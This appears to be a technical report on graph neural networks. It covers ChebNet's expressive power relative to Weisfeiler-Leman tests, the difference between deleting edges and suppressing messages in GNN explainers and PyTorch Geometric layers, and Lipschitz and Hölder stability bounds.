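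When node features differ, the eigenvalue can again help distinguish graphs. In the previous section's example, one graph has two nitrogens at opposite corners of the ring, the other has one nitrogen in each triangle, and 1-WL cannot tell them apart. Let $x$ be 1 at each nitrogen and 0 at each carbon. In both graphs, $Lx$ is 1 at the nitrogens and $-\frac12$ at the carbons. After rescaling, the ring has 0 at the nitrogens and $-\frac12$ at the carbons, while the triangles have $\frac13$ at the nitrogens and $-\frac23$ at the carbons. ReLU followed by a sum readout then gives 0 for the ring and $\frac23$ for the triangles.

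### Tests with random weights

Balcilar and colleagues checked these predictions on all 11,117 connected graphs with eight nodes, which form more than 61 million pairs. They gave each network three layers with random weights and counted a pair as unseparated if the outputs stayed within $10^{-3}$ of each other across 100 runs. Node degrees served as input features, so no network had to compute them. Another dataset, EXP, contains 600 pairs of graphs that 1-WL cannot distinguish, and the two graphs in each pair belong to different classes.

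| Method | Eight-node pairs not separated | EXP pairs not separated | EXP accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-WL | 312 | 600 | – |
| GIN | 386 | 600 | 50% |
| GCN | 4,775 | 600 | 50% |
| ChebNet | 44 | 71 | 82% |

GCN failed to distinguish about twelve times as many eight-node pairs as GIN, even when given the node degrees. ChebNet's 44 failures fit the theory closely. In 19 pairs the two graphs have the same $\lambda_{\max}$, and in the other 25 $\lambda_{\max}$ differs but the graphs are regular. Adding 0.01 to the diagonal of $L$, so that $L\mathbf 1$ is no longer zero, removed those 25 failures but not the other 19.

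ChebNet's advantage depends on how the implementation sets $\lambda_{\max}$. Many programs set it to 2 for every graph to avoid computing it, and Balcilar and colleagues report that ChebNet then does no better than the other message-passing networks. Two implementations of ChebNet can therefore differ in which graphs they distinguish.

*Expressiveness and Approximation Properties of Graph Neural Networks* leaves open whether $\lambda_{\max}$ can separate graphs that higher-dimensional tests cannot. Balcilar and colleagues cite a result that rules this out for 3-WL. If 3-WL cannot distinguish two graphs, the trace of $L^m$ is the same for both graphs for every $m$. These traces determine all the eigenvalues of $L$, so the graphs also have the same $\lambda_{\max}$. ChebNet can therefore distinguish some graphs that 1-WL cannot, but none that 3-WL cannot.

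### Spectral and message-passing networks

Machine learning researchers have mostly studied message passing with tools from logic and graph isomorphism, while signal processing researchers have studied spectral networks through eigenvalues. Vasileiou and colleagues, who come from both groups, argue that this division is largely artificial. A spectral layer with a polynomial filter is a message-passing network in which each multiplication by the graph matrix is one step. They add that results about polynomial filters alone are often not specific to spectral methods.

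Their comparison covers matrices that a message-passing network can apply to any list of node values in finitely many layers. These include the adjacency matrix and the usual Laplacians, but not a Laplacian divided by each graph's own $\lambda_{\max}$, because $\lambda_{\max}$ differs between decalin and bicyclopentyl, which no message-passing network can distinguish. For the matrices covered, they prove that spectral networks with continuous filters are no more powerful than 1-WL.

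They also state that such networks always match 1-WL, but their proof of this direction uses the adjacency matrix. The ring and the prism with equal features are a counterexample for the normalised Laplacian.

Vasileiou and colleagues also show that the two families can differ when one network must work for all graphs. The adjacency matrix of a complete graph with $n+1$ nodes has the eigenvalue $n$. The filter $\sin\lambda$ maps this eigenvalue to $\sin n$, which keeps oscillating as $n$ grows. The output of a fixed ReLU network with polynomial filters eventually becomes a single polynomial in $n$, so it cannot stay close to $\sin n$. Polynomials can approximate any continuous filter if all eigenvalues lie in one bounded interval, as they do for the normalised Laplacian.

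The spectral view also explains performance differences that a comparison with 1-WL does not. On an $r$-regular graph, GCN multiplies the pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1 - \lambda r/(r+1)$, up to the learned weights. Balcilar and colleagues derive the same expression, with the average degree in place of $r$, as an approximation for other graphs. GCN leaves the constant pattern unchanged, but on a ring it shrinks the alternating pattern to a third of its size and changes its sign. GraphConv with scalar weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ multiplies each pattern by $w_1 + w_2r(1-\lambda)$. Choosing $w_1 = r$ and $w_2 = -1$ gives $r\lambda$, which removes the constant pattern and strengthens the alternating one.

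*Breaking the Limits of Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* tests this on a grid, where networks had to reproduce a filtered version of the input. The table gives $R^2$, the share of variation each network explained. GNNML1, a layer from the same paper, consists of GraphConv's two terms plus a product of two linear maps of the node's own vector.

| Filter to reproduce | GCN | GIN | GNNML1 | ChebNet |
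|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep slow variation | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Keep fast variation | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Keep a middle band | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.82 |

Balcilar and colleagues attribute GNNML1's result on fast variation to its separate weights for a node and its neighbours, which GraphConv also has. A middle band is harder because the multiplier has to rise and then fall as $\lambda$ grows. Before the activation, the multiplier in one GraphConv layer can only be a straight line in $\lambda$, whereas in a ChebNet layer with three or more terms it can be a curve.

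## What deleting an edge does in GraphConv, GCN and ChebNet

Many explanation methods remove edges and record how the output changes. In a GraphConv layer, removing an edge takes one message away from each endpoint and leaves all other messages unchanged. GCN and ChebNet normalise by degree, so removing an edge also changes the coefficients on the endpoints' other messages. An explainer can let those coefficients change or hold them fixed, and the software often does one or the other without notifying the user.

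### Two ways to remove an edge

Di Mauro and colleagues compare two operations on a set $U$ of edges. Structural deletion recomputes degrees and everything else that depends on the edge set. Message suppression keeps all coefficients and sets the messages along $U$ to zero in every layer.

The example is a star with a centre and three leaves. All features and weights are 1, and we remove one edge. The table gives the centre's value after one layer, before the activation.

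| Layer | Intact star | Deletion | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphConv | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| GCN | 1.311 | 1.150 | 0.957 |
| ChebNet, term $T_1(\tilde L)$ with $\lambda_{\max}=2$ | −1.732 | −1.414 | −1.155 |

GraphConv adds the centre's own value of 1 to a message of 1 from each leaf, so losing one message lowers the sum by exactly 1. In GCN, the intact centre has the value $\frac14 + \frac{3}{\sqrt8}$. Deletion lowers its degree from 3 to 2 and gives $\frac13 + \frac{2}{\sqrt6}$, while suppression keeps the old degree and gives $\frac14 + \frac{2}{\sqrt8}$. In ChebNet, the value is $-\frac{3}{\sqrt3}$ for the intact centre, $-\frac{2}{\sqrt2}$ after deletion and $-\frac{2}{\sqrt3}$ after suppression.

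In GCN, the leaves change too, from a starting value of 0.854 each. Deletion raises the two leaves that stay connected to 0.908 and the disconnected leaf to 1. Suppression keeps the first two at 0.854 and lowers the third to 0.5. A sum readout therefore rises from 3.871 to 3.966 under deletion and falls to 3.164 under suppression. If this readout were the score for the predicted class, the edge's deletion fidelity would be −0.095 under deletion, which suggests that the edge counts slightly against the class, and 0.707 under suppression, which suggests that it counts strongly in favour.

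Di Mauro and colleagues regard neither intervention as the correct one. Deletion shows what the network would output for a graph without the edge. Suppression shows how much the output depends on one message when the rest of the layer's set-up stays fixed. Like deletion, suppression can take the network outside its training data, because it may produce internal values that no training graph produced.

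### When deletion and suppression agree

The condition for agreement concerns layers of the form

$$h_v^{(t)} = \phi\Big(h_v^{(t-1)},\ \mathrm{AGG}\big(\{\!\{\, c_{uv}\,\psi(h_u^{(t-1)}, h_v^{(t-1)}) : u\in N(v)\,\}\!\}\big)\Big),$$

where $\psi$ computes a message, $\phi$ updates the node, and the coefficient $c_{uv}$ may depend on the edge set and on the current node vectors. Di Mauro and colleagues define two properties. AGG *absorbs zero* if extra messages equal to zero make no difference to its result. The coefficients are *edge-set free* if, given the same node vectors, the surviving edges keep theirs whichever other edges are missing.

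**Theorem 4** (Di Mauro and colleagues). Suppose that in every layer AGG absorbs zero and the coefficients are edge-set free, and that the readout depends only on the final node vectors. Then deleting $U$ gives the same output as suppressing it for every graph, every choice of weights and every $U$.

The proof is by induction on the layers. The computations under deletion and suppression start from the same features. Suppose they have produced the same node vectors after $t-1$ layers. Then the messages $\psi$ along the surviving edges agree. Deletion recomputes the coefficients on these messages, but they keep their old values because they are edge-set free. Suppression uses the old coefficients and gives AGG an extra zero for each removed edge, which doesn't change its output. Both computations therefore give $\phi$ the same inputs and produce the same new vectors. After the last layer the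 readouts also agree, because neither intervention removes a node.

GraphConv meets both requirements because its coefficients are all 1 and adding a zero to a sum changes nothing. Its messages are $h_u^{(t-1)}W_2$, and the term $h_v^{(t-1)}W_1$ is part of $\phi$. GCN and ChebNet also use sums, but their coefficients depend on node degrees, and therefore on the edge set. The interventions can then differ, as they do on the star, although the theorem does not imply that they must. ChebNet with $K=1$ is a trivial exception because it sends no messages, so neither intervention has any effect.

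The result for GraphConv depends on the plain sum. *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.graph_conv*, from the widely used graph network library PyTorch Geometric, uses the sum by default but also offers an average and a maximum. With an average, the three leaves of the star contribute 1. Deleting an edge leaves the average at 1, but suppression replaces one message with zero and lowers the average to $\frac23$. With a maximum, deletion and suppression give different results when all messages are negative, because the added zero becomes the largest.

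In a check on untrained networks, Di Mauro and colleagues removed each possible set of edges from a small irregular graph and recorded the largest difference between the outputs under the two interventions. The difference was 0.000 for GIN and for GraphSAGE with a sum, which has the same form as GraphConv. It was 0.605 for GCN and 0.410 for GraphSAGE with an average, even though the two versions of GraphSAGE had the same weights.

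Theorem 4 also assumes that the node features are fixed. Suppose each node of the star has its own degree as its feature. GraphConv then gives the centre $3+3=6$. Suppressing one message gives 5, and so does deleting the edge if the features stay the same. If the software recomputes the features, deleting the edge gives 4, because the centre's own feature drops to 2. The same problem arises with other features computed from the graph, such as one that marks every node in a triangle.

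When AGG is a sum, the difference between the interventions in the first layer has a simple form. The removed messages contribute nothing in either case, so only the surviving ones matter:

$$\Delta_v = \sum_{\text{surviving } u}\big[c_{uv}^{\text{after}} - c_{uv}^{\text{before}}\big]\,\psi(x_u,x_v).$$

For GCN, the sum must include the node's connection to itself. At the centre of the star, this connection adds $\frac13-\frac14 = 0.083$, and each of the two remaining leaves adds $\frac{1}{\sqrt6}-\frac{1}{\sqrt8} = 0.055$. The total, 0.193, is the gap between 1.150 and 0.957. A large change in the coefficients need not produce a large gap, because messages of opposite sign can cancel.

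### How far one deletion reaches

Let $u$ and $v$ be the endpoints of a deleted edge, with degrees $d_u$ and $d_v$ before the deletion. In a GraphConv layer with unchanged inputs, $v$ loses $x_uW_2$, $u$ loses $x_vW_2$, and no other node changes. A GCN layer also changes the endpoints' other neighbours. If $w$ is a neighbour of $v$, the coefficient on the message from $v$ to $w$ goes from

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+d_v)(1+d_w)}} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_v(1+d_w)}}.$$

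In GCN, deleting an edge at node $v$ multiplies the weight of each of $v$'s other edges by $\sqrt{(1+d_v)/d_v}$, where $d_v$ is the degree of $v$ before the deletion. This factor is 1.155 for the centre of the star, so the two remaining leaves rose from 0.854 to 0.908 even though neither was an endpoint of the deleted edge. With $L$ layers, a deletion can affect nodes up to $L$ steps from an endpoint in GCN but only $L-1$ steps in GraphConv. The extra step corresponds to GCN being one round ahead of colour refinement.

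Suppressing a message and deleting its edge still have different effects at nodes with many neighbours, where a single edge hardly changes the degree. Each coefficient changes less, but more coefficients change. On a star with 100 leaves, suppressing one message lowers the centre's GCN value by 0.070, while deleting the edge lowers it by 0.036. The changes in the other 99 messages make up for about half of the loss. This is because, with equal features, the centre's value is roughly proportional to the square root of its degree $d$. Removing one neighbour lowers $\sqrt d$ by about $1/(2\sqrt d)$, whereas a single message is proportional to $1/\sqrt d$.

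The extra step also matters for explainers that first cut out part of the graph. *CF-GNNExplainer*, which searches for counterfactuals by deleting edges, defines the relevant subgraph for an $\ell$-layer network as the nodes and edges within $\ell$ steps of the node being explained. That is enough for GraphConv. For one GCN layer at a leaf of the three-leaf star, the subgraph contains only the leaf and the centre. If the explainer computes degrees inside it, the centre has degree 1 instead of 3, and the leaf gets the value 1 instead of 0.854. The search would also miss the edges from the centre to the other leaves, although deleting one of them changes this leaf's value. A GCN explainer can avoid both errors by extending the subgraph one more step.

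For a ChebNet layer with $K\ge 2$ terms and a fixed $\lambda_{\max}$, deletion can reach nodes up to $K-1$ steps from an endpoint, and suppression up to $K-2$ steps. If the software recomputes $\lambda_{\max}$ for each graph, a deletion can affect every node. For example, a graph made of two separate triangles has $\lambda_{\max}=1.5$. Deleting an edge from one triangle turns it into a path and raises $\lambda_{\max}$ for the whole graph to 2. Suppose the other triangle has one nitrogen, with feature 1, and two carbons, with feature 0. The term $T_1(\tilde L)$ then goes from $\frac13$ to 0 at the nitrogen and from $-\frac23$ to $-\frac12$ at the carbons, although no path connects these atoms to the deleted edge. An explainer could therefore give a high score to an edge that has no connection to the node whose prediction it is explaining.

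### Where explainers apply their masks

GNNExplainer learns a number between 0 and 1 for each edge. In the formula that Ying and colleagues minimise, this mask multiplies the adjacency matrix:

$$\min_M\; -\log P_\Phi\big(Y=y \mid G = A_c\odot\mathrm{sigmoid}(M),\ X = X_c\big).$$

Here $A_c$ is the adjacency matrix of the node's computation graph, $X_c$ holds its features, $M$ contains the numbers to learn, and $\odot$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. Taken literally, the formula gives the network a graph with fractional edges. A GCN would compute node degrees from that graph, so an edge with mask value 0.5 would count as half a neighbour. Setting the mask value to 0 would amount to structural deletion.

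In PyTorch Geometric's version of GNNExplainer, by contrast, the layer computes the complete message, including any degree normalisation, before `explain_message` multiplies it by the mask (*Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.message_passing*). The layer then adds up the results. The degrees don't depend on the mask, so a mask value of 0 means message suppression. Where a layer adds self-loops, as GCN does, these get a fixed mask value of 1. Debian's *utils.py*, a packaged copy of the library's helper code, attaches the same mask to every message-passing layer, so the explainer cannot keep an edge in one layer and suppress it in the next.

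On the three-leaf star, a mask value of 0.5 on one edge gives the centre a GCN value of 1.260 if the mask enters the adjacency matrix and 1.134 if it multiplies the message. Someone who applies GNNExplainer to a GCN therefore needs to know which version they are running. In GraphConv the two versions are equivalent at every mask value, and both give 3.5 in this example.

CF-GNNExplainer uses structural deletion. For a one-layer GCN, the paper writes the masked network as

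$$\mathrm{softmax}\big[\bar D^{-1/2}(P\odot A_v + I)\,\bar D^{-1/2}X_vW\big],$$

where $P$ is the mask and $\bar D$ contains the degrees of $P\odot A_v$ plus 1 for each node's connection to itself. The mask multiplies $A_v$ but not $I$, so a node always keeps its own message. During the search, the method updates a matrix of real numbers by gradient descent, but it rounds them to 0 or 1 before it tests a candidate. A proposed counterfactual therefore comes with the network's prediction for a graph that really lacks the deleted edges.

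The difference between suppressing a message and deleting an edge matters because a counterfactual explanation is an edited graph, and running a GCN on that graph gives the result of deletion. Suppose a classifier assigns the star's centre to one class if its value is above 1 and to another if it is below. Suppressing one message gives 0.957, which changes the class, but deleting the edge gives 1.150, which does not. A method that searched by suppression would therefore report a counterfactual even though the class stays the same on the edited graph. For GCN and ChebNet, such a method needs to run the network again on the edited graph. For GraphConv, Theorem 4 guarantees that suppression and deletion give the same result, provided that the mask is exactly 0 or 1.

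### Whether a zero edge weight deletes the edge

Many layers accept a weight for each edge, with 1 as the default. Setting a weight to zero is more convenient than building a new graph, and it lets an explainer use gradients. *COMBINEX* (Giorgi, Silvestri and Tolomei, 2025) uses this idea in a counterfactual explainer that learns edge weights between 0 and 1 together with changes to the node features. It keeps an edge if its final weight is above 0.5, and it doesn't need the full matrix of edge values that CF-GNNExplainer uses. The paper states one theorem each for GraphConv, GCN and ChebNet about whether giving an edge zero weight is equivalent to deleting it.

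For GCN they claim that it is. The claim is correct if the layer computes degrees by adding up edge weights, but their proof passes over this point. It argues that both methods eliminate the contribution of the edge, so the normalised matrices must be equal. Message suppression also eliminates the contribution of the edge, and it gives a different result. What makes the theorem true is the formula for the degree in the code. In PyTorch Geometric, the GCN layer uses

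$$\hat d_i = 1 + \sum_{j\in N(i)} e_{ji},$$

where $e_{ji}$ is the weight on the edge from $j$ to $i$. Setting the weight to zero in both directions lowers each endpoint's degree by 1, exactly as deletion does.

The one exception is when the layer stores its normalised coefficients after the first run and reuses them, an option that is off by default and saves time if the graph never changes. With this option on, later runs ignore new edge weights and even a new list of edges. Setting an edge's weight to zero or deleting the edge then has no effect on the output, so an explainer would rate every edge as unimportant.

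For GraphConv, Giorgi and colleagues again claim equivalence, but they prove it for a different layer. Their formula is

$$H = \sigma\big(D^{-1}A\,XW + XW\big),$$

with each node's connection to itself included in $A$. This takes an average over neighbours and uses one weight matrix for everything. The layer of Morris and colleagues takes a plain sum and has separate matrices for a node and its neighbours, and so does the PyTorch Geometric code.

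The conclusion holds for the original layer because a zero weight removes one term from the sum $\sum_{u} e_{uv}h_uW_2$, and no other term depends on that weight. For the formula in *COMBINEX*, the conclusion depends on how the layer computes $D$. The last step of the proof equates a matrix that uses the new degrees with one that uses $D$, and the two differ if $D$ still contains the old degrees. At the centre of the star with all features 1, the averaged term is $\frac33$ with the new degrees and $\frac34$ with the old ones. The library's closest equivalent, GraphConv with an average, has the same problem. A zero weight removes the message from the sum, but the layer still counts that message when it divides, so the result is not the same as deleting the edge.

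For ChebNet, Giorgi and colleagues claim that the equivalence holds for $K=1$ but may fail for $K>1$. Their formula sums from $k=0$ to $K-1$, so $K$ is the number of terms, as in this report. They describe $K=1$ as similar to GCN, but in their formula it leaves only the term $T_0(\tilde L)=I$, so the equivalence holds because edges have no effect. They used $K=1$ for the ChebNet models in their experiments, which affects how to interpret any results about edge edits on those models.

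Their argument against equivalence for $K>1$ is that information may still travel between the endpoints along alternative paths, but these paths also exist after a deletion, so they don't make a zero edge weight different from a deletion. In a triangle with nodes $u$, $v$ and $w$, deleting the edge between $u$ and $v$ leaves the path through $w$. With $\lambda_{\max}=2$, the entry of $T_2(\tilde L)=2\tilde L^2-I$ that multiplies $v$'s vector in the sum for $u$ is $\frac12$ in the intact triangle. After the deletion it is 1, because $u$ and $v$ now have degree 1 and the coefficients along the remaining path are larger. A zero edge weight also gives 1, while suppression gives $\frac12$.

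For every $K$, setting an edge's weight to zero is equivalent to deleting the edge, as long as the layer computes the Laplacian from the edge weights. Both give the same adjacency matrix, and therefore the same degrees, $L$, largest eigenvalue and polynomials in $\tilde L$. PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.utils.laplacian* sums edge weights to get the degrees, and its *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.cheb_conv* passes the weights to that function before computing any polynomial term. A later version of the layer in PyTorch Geometric does the same.

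The ChebNet code creates $K$ weight matrices and applies the first to the node vectors alone, so $K$ is the number of Chebyshev terms. If the user does not specify $\lambda_{\max}$, the code uses twice the largest entry of the Laplacian. That entry is 1 for the default normalised Laplacian, so the code sets $\lambda_{\max}$ to 2 for every graph, and deleting an edge does not change it.

Users who want the exact eigenvalue can compute it in advance and pass it to the layer. If they then set an edge weight to zero without updating the eigenvalue, the result can differ from that of actually deleting the edge. In the example of the two triangles, the layer would keep using 1.5, although the edited graph's eigenvalue is 2.

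The table shows the effect of setting an edge weight or an explainer's mask to zero in this library. The layer receives the edge weight as part of the graph, while the mask multiplies the message after the layer has computed it.

| Layer and setting | Zero edge weight | Zero explainer mask |
|---|---|---|
| GraphConv with a sum | same as deletion and suppression | same as deletion and suppression |
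| GraphConv with an average | suppression | suppression |
| GCN | deletion | suppression |
| GCN with stored coefficients | no effect | suppression |
| ChebNet, $K\ge2$, default $\lambda_{\max}$ | deletion | suppression |
| ChebNet, $K=1$ | no effect | no effect |

These equivalences apply to weights of exactly zero, but *COMBINEX* uses fractional weights during its search. Its pseudocode accepts and stores a fractional graph as a counterfactual if it changes the prediction, whereas according to the text, the final counterfactual uses the rounded weights. If lowering an edge's weight to 0.6 changes the prediction, rounding restores the weight to 1, and the prediction may change back. Confirming that the counterfactual works therefore requires running the model again on the rounded graph.

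### How much the choice matters in trained networks

Di Mauro and colleagues tested whether the choice of intervention affects measured fidelity in trained networks. They used 22 pairs of dataset and architecture, drawn from nine graph classification datasets (four synthetic and five real) and three architectures (GIN, GCN and GATv2). GATv2 weights neighbours by learned attention scores that sum to 1 over each neighbourhood, so removing one neighbour changes the weights of the others. For each pair, they trained 40 networks, ten at each depth from two to five layers, and explained up to 50 test graphs per network.

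The explainer was integrated gradients, which gives every edge a gate between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). It gradually opens all the gates together and scores each edge by its gate's total contribution to the change in output. The scores sum to the output with all gates open minus the output with all gates closed. Applying the gates before degree normalisation corresponds to deletion, and applying them to the finished messages corresponds to suppression.

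In the GCN star, edge scores can differ greatly depending on where the gates are placed. With a sum readout, the intact star gives 3.871. Closing all gates before the normalisation leaves four isolated nodes with value 1 each, which sum to 4. By symmetry, each edge gets a third of the difference, which is −0.043. Closing the gates on the messages instead leaves a sum of $\frac14+3\cdot\frac12=1.75$, so each edge gets 0.707.

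Di Mauro and colleagues built one ranking with each kind of gate and then measured the deletion fidelity of both rankings under both interventions. Let $F_{SM}$ be the area under the fidelity curve for a ranking built by structural deletion and evaluated by message suppression, and define $F_{SS}$, $F_{MS}$ and $F_{MM}$ in the same way. The two comparisons are

$$C_S = F_{SS} - F_{MS}, \qquad C_M = F_{MM} - F_{SM}.$$

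$C_S$ is the advantage of the deletion-based ranking when deletion is the test, and $C_M$ is the advantage of the suppression-based ranking when suppression is the test. Their sum $D = C_S + C_M$ is the interaction, which is zero if the choice of test doesn't change how the two rankings compare.

Theorem 4 predicts that the two interventions give the same result for GIN, which uses a plain sum. In all nine GIN pairs, the predicted class's logit (the network's raw output for that class, before conversion to a probability) differed between the interventions by no more than 0.00001, which is small enough to be rounding error.

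Two of the other 13 pairs were unusable because the networks for one dataset had learned too little. The interaction was positive in 10 of the remaining 11, and in each of those 10 it was positive for all ten training seeds. The table shows five of the 11.

| Dataset | Architecture | $C_S$ | $C_M$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes | GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 | 3.123 |
| Mutagenicity | GCN | 0.892 | 0.222 | 1.114 |
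| Mutagenicity | GATv2 | 0.168 | 0.107 | 0.275 |
| Synth-Dist | GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 | 1.131 |
| BA-2Motifs | GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 | −0.263 |

In nine of the 11 pairs, each ranking did better under the intervention that produced it. A comparison of two explainers on a GCN can therefore favour the one whose masks match the evaluation code. In Synth-Dist, where the label depends on the distance between two planted patterns, the suppression-based ranking did better under both tests. The interaction was still positive because that ranking's lead was much larger under suppression.

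The exception is BA-2Motifs, where the interaction was positive with two layers and negative with three, four and five, and the confidence interval for the average includes zero. The result also depends on whether edges are removed in one direction or both. Software stores an undirected edge as two directed ones, and the main experiment ranked and removed these separately, so it could remove the message from $u$ to $v$ and keep the one from $v$ to $u$. When Di Mauro and colleagues removed both directions together, the interaction for BA-2Motifs became 0.332, and all 11 pairs showed a positive interaction. Removing both directions is the more natural test for a chemist who asks about a bond.

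When the output was the probability of the predicted class instead of the logit, the count was again 10 of 11, but the exception was a different dataset.

The results for GNNExplainer are less clear. When Di Mauro and colleagues kept the library version's ranking fixed and changed only the evaluation, the area under the curve differed detectably in seven of the 11 pairs. It was larger under suppression in five and under deletion in two. They also built a version whose mask acts before the normalisation, but each version did better under its own intervention in only four pairs. Repeated runs of GNNExplainer on the same graph often gave weakly related rankings, so part of the difference between the versions may be noise from the optimisation.

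The experiment did not include trained GraphConv or ChebNet models. This is a small gap for GraphConv with a sum, because Theorem 4 covers every choice of weights and a test could only reveal software errors. For ChebNet with $K\ge2$, the star proves that deletion and suppression can differ, but the experiment did not measure the size of the effect in trained networks. Because the two interventions are equivalent only in some architectures, the same masking method can measure different things in different networks. If a study applies the library's GNNExplainer to GraphConv and GCN, the GraphConv scores describe both deletion and suppression, but the GCN scores describe only suppression. A difference between the two sets of scores may come from the normalisation rather than from what the networks have learned.

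## How far predictions move when a graph is perturbed

The 1-WL test determines whether any message-passing network can give two graphs different outputs, but not how large the difference is, which could be 10 or $10^{-7}$. The size matters when editing a graph to explain a prediction, because the label changes only if the scores move far enough. Stability theory gives upper bounds on this movement, and some recent work adds lower bounds.

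A function $f$ on graphs is Lipschitz with constant $C$, for a given distance $d$ between graphs, if

$$\|f(G) - f(H)\| \le C\, d(G,H) \quad\text{for all graphs } G \text{ and } H.$$

A Lipschitz bound can guarantee that small perturbations of a graph $G$ leave its predicted label unchanged. Suppose the predicted class's score on $G$ exceeds every other class's score by at least $m$, and each of these differences is Lipschitz with constant $C$. Then every graph closer to $G$ than $m/C$ has the same predicted label, so a counterfactual, meaning a graph with a different predicted label, is at least $m/C$ away.

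The guarantee is useful only if the distance suits the network. Counting edited edges, for example, puts the six-node ring some distance from the two triangles, although message-passing networks give both the same output.

### The Tree Mover's Distance

*Tree Mover's Distance* (Chuang and Jegelka, 2022) compares graphs by their computation trees.

1. List the computation tree of height $L$ for every node of each graph.
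2. If one list is shorter, fill it up with blank trees. A blank tree is a single node whose feature vector is zero.
3. Pair the trees of the two lists so that the total cost is as small as possible. The cost of a pair is the distance between the root features plus a weight times the cost of pairing the subtrees below the roots, which follows the same rules.

If no node has a zero feature vector, the distance is positive exactly when $L$ rounds of 1-WL distinguish the graphs.

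**Theorem 5** (Chuang and Jegelka). Let each layer compute $h_v^{(t)} = \varphi_t\big(h_v^{(t-1)} + \sum_{u\in N(v)} h_u^{(t-1)}\big)$, and let the readout be $\varphi_{L+1}\big(\sum_v h_v^{(L)}\big)$. If $\varphi_t$ has Lipschitz constant $K_t$ and $\varphi_t(0)=0$, then

$$|f(G)-f(H)| \le K_1K_2\cdots K_{L+1}\cdot \mathrm{TMD}(G,H),$$

where a difference $k$ levels below the root counts $\binom{L}{k}$ times.

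The binomial weights come from applying the layer repeatedly. Without the functions $\varphi_t$, one layer multiplies the node features by $I+A$, so $L$ layers multiply them by $(I+A)^L = \sum_k \binom{L}{k}A^k$.

In a star with three leaves and all features equal to 1, deleting one edge changes the trees of every node that can reach it within the number of layers. With one layer, the centre's tree loses a leaf and the disconnected leaf's tree loses the centre, so the distance is 2. If every $\varphi_t$ leaves its input unchanged, the output falls from 10 to 8, a drop equal to the bound. With two layers, the trees lose two nodes one level below their roots and six nodes two levels below. The distance is $2\cdot2 + 1\cdot6 = 10$, and the output falls from 28 to 18.

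The published theorem omits the condition $\varphi_t(0)=0$, but the proof needs it to keep the vectors of blank nodes at zero in every layer. For example, if $\varphi_1$ returns 1 for every input, its Lipschitz constant is 0, so the bound is 0. But the second layer computes each node's degree plus 1, which changes when an edge is deleted. Networks with biases need a larger constant that also depends on the size of the node vectors.

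A similar bound holds for GraphConv. If the network has no biases, uses ReLU or tanh as its activation, and keeps the norms of $W_1$ and $W_2$ to at most $a$ and $b$ in every layer, then a difference $k$ levels down is multiplied by at most $\binom{L}{k}a^{L-k}b^k$. Chuang and Jegelka prove a bound for a closely related layer that applies a separate function to the neighbour sum.

They also bound the distance that deleting an edge $\{u,v\}$ can cause. The bound combines the number of walks that reach one endpoint with the size of the tree behind the other, so it is largest for edges in well-connected parts of the graph. For the star and two layers, it gives 12 instead of 10 because it counts two losses when a walk crosses the deleted edge twice.

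For networks that average over neighbours, Chuang and Jegelka divide each matching cost by the number of pairs and state that the same bound holds. The bound can fail when the collections differ in size. For example, an average readout gives 1 for a graph with one node of feature 1 and 0 for a graph with two unconnected nodes of features 1 and −1, but the distance between the graphs is only $\frac12$. Their averaging layer, which they call GCN, lacks the square-root normalisation of Kipf and Welling.

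On MUTAG, the distance between graphs correlated strongly with the difference in trained GINs' outputs. Chuang and Jegelka also dropped nodes and edges at random and found the bound reasonably tight, but they estimated its constant from sampled graphs, so the bound isn't guaranteed to hold for other graphs. The distance also helps predict how well a network transfers to new data. Chuang and Jegelka trained GINs on carcinogenicity labels for one of four groups of rodents and tested them on the other three. The loss of accuracy correlated at 0.71 with the distance between the groups' data, compared with 0.49 for an older distance based on averaged node vectors.

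### When different graphs get nearly equal outputs

A network that gives every graph the same output satisfies any upper bound on how far predictions move. Böker, Levie and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-grained Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks*, prove a converse for graphs without features. Two graphs are close in the paper's graph distance if and only if every message-passing network up to some number of layers and some Lipschitz constant gives them close outputs. How close the outputs must be does not depend on the size of the graphs.

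The result applies only to networks that divide every neighbour sum by the number of nodes in the graph. In a ring of 1,000 nodes that all have feature 1, each neighbour sum is 2, which becomes 0.002 after the division. All large graphs with few edges per node are therefore close to the graph with no edges, which makes the distance less informative for large molecules. The proof also works by contradiction, from a limit of counterexamples, so it gives no formula for how the output difference depends on the distance.

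Böker and colleagues tested untrained networks on a sequence of 50 random graphs, each with 30 nodes, that grew gradually closer to the last graph. The outputs of both GIN and GraphConv followed the graph distance more closely as the node vectors got wider, and GraphConv depended less on the width and the number of layers. Random weights also preserved enough information for classification. With node vectors of 512 numbers and only the output layers trained, GraphConv classified 65.8% of IMDB-BINARY correctly, against 59.1% with full training. On REDDIT-BINARY, full training was more accurate, at 82.4% against 77.2%.

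Davidson and Dym (2024), in *On the Hölder Stability of Multiset and Graph Neural Networks*, ask how fast the output difference can shrink as two graphs become more alike. A lower Hölder bound has the form

$$\|f(G)-f(H)\| \ge c\, d(G,H)^{\alpha}, \qquad c>0.$$

At a distance of 0.1, an exponent of $\alpha=1$ guarantees a difference of at least $0.1c$, but $\alpha=3$ guarantees only $0.001c$. No fixed ReLU network has such a bound for all inputs, so Davidson and Dym take the root mean square of the difference over random weights.

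The basic example compares the multisets $\{-\varepsilon,\varepsilon\}$ and $\{-2\varepsilon,2\varepsilon\}$, which have the same sum. If $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-b)$ is applied to each number before summing, the sums differ only when the kink at $b$ falls between $-2\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$. This happens with probability proportional to $\varepsilon$, and the sums then differ by an amount of order $\varepsilon$. The mean square difference is therefore of order $\varepsilon^3$, which gives $\alpha = \frac32$.

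A smooth activation separates the two multisets for almost every $b$, but the difference is only of order $\varepsilon^2$ because the first-order terms cancel. For the sigmoid with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the difference is at most about 0.00003. With $n$ numbers per multiset, more terms can cancel, and the exponent is at least $n$. This may help explain the tiny gaps that Amir and colleagues measured with analytic activations.

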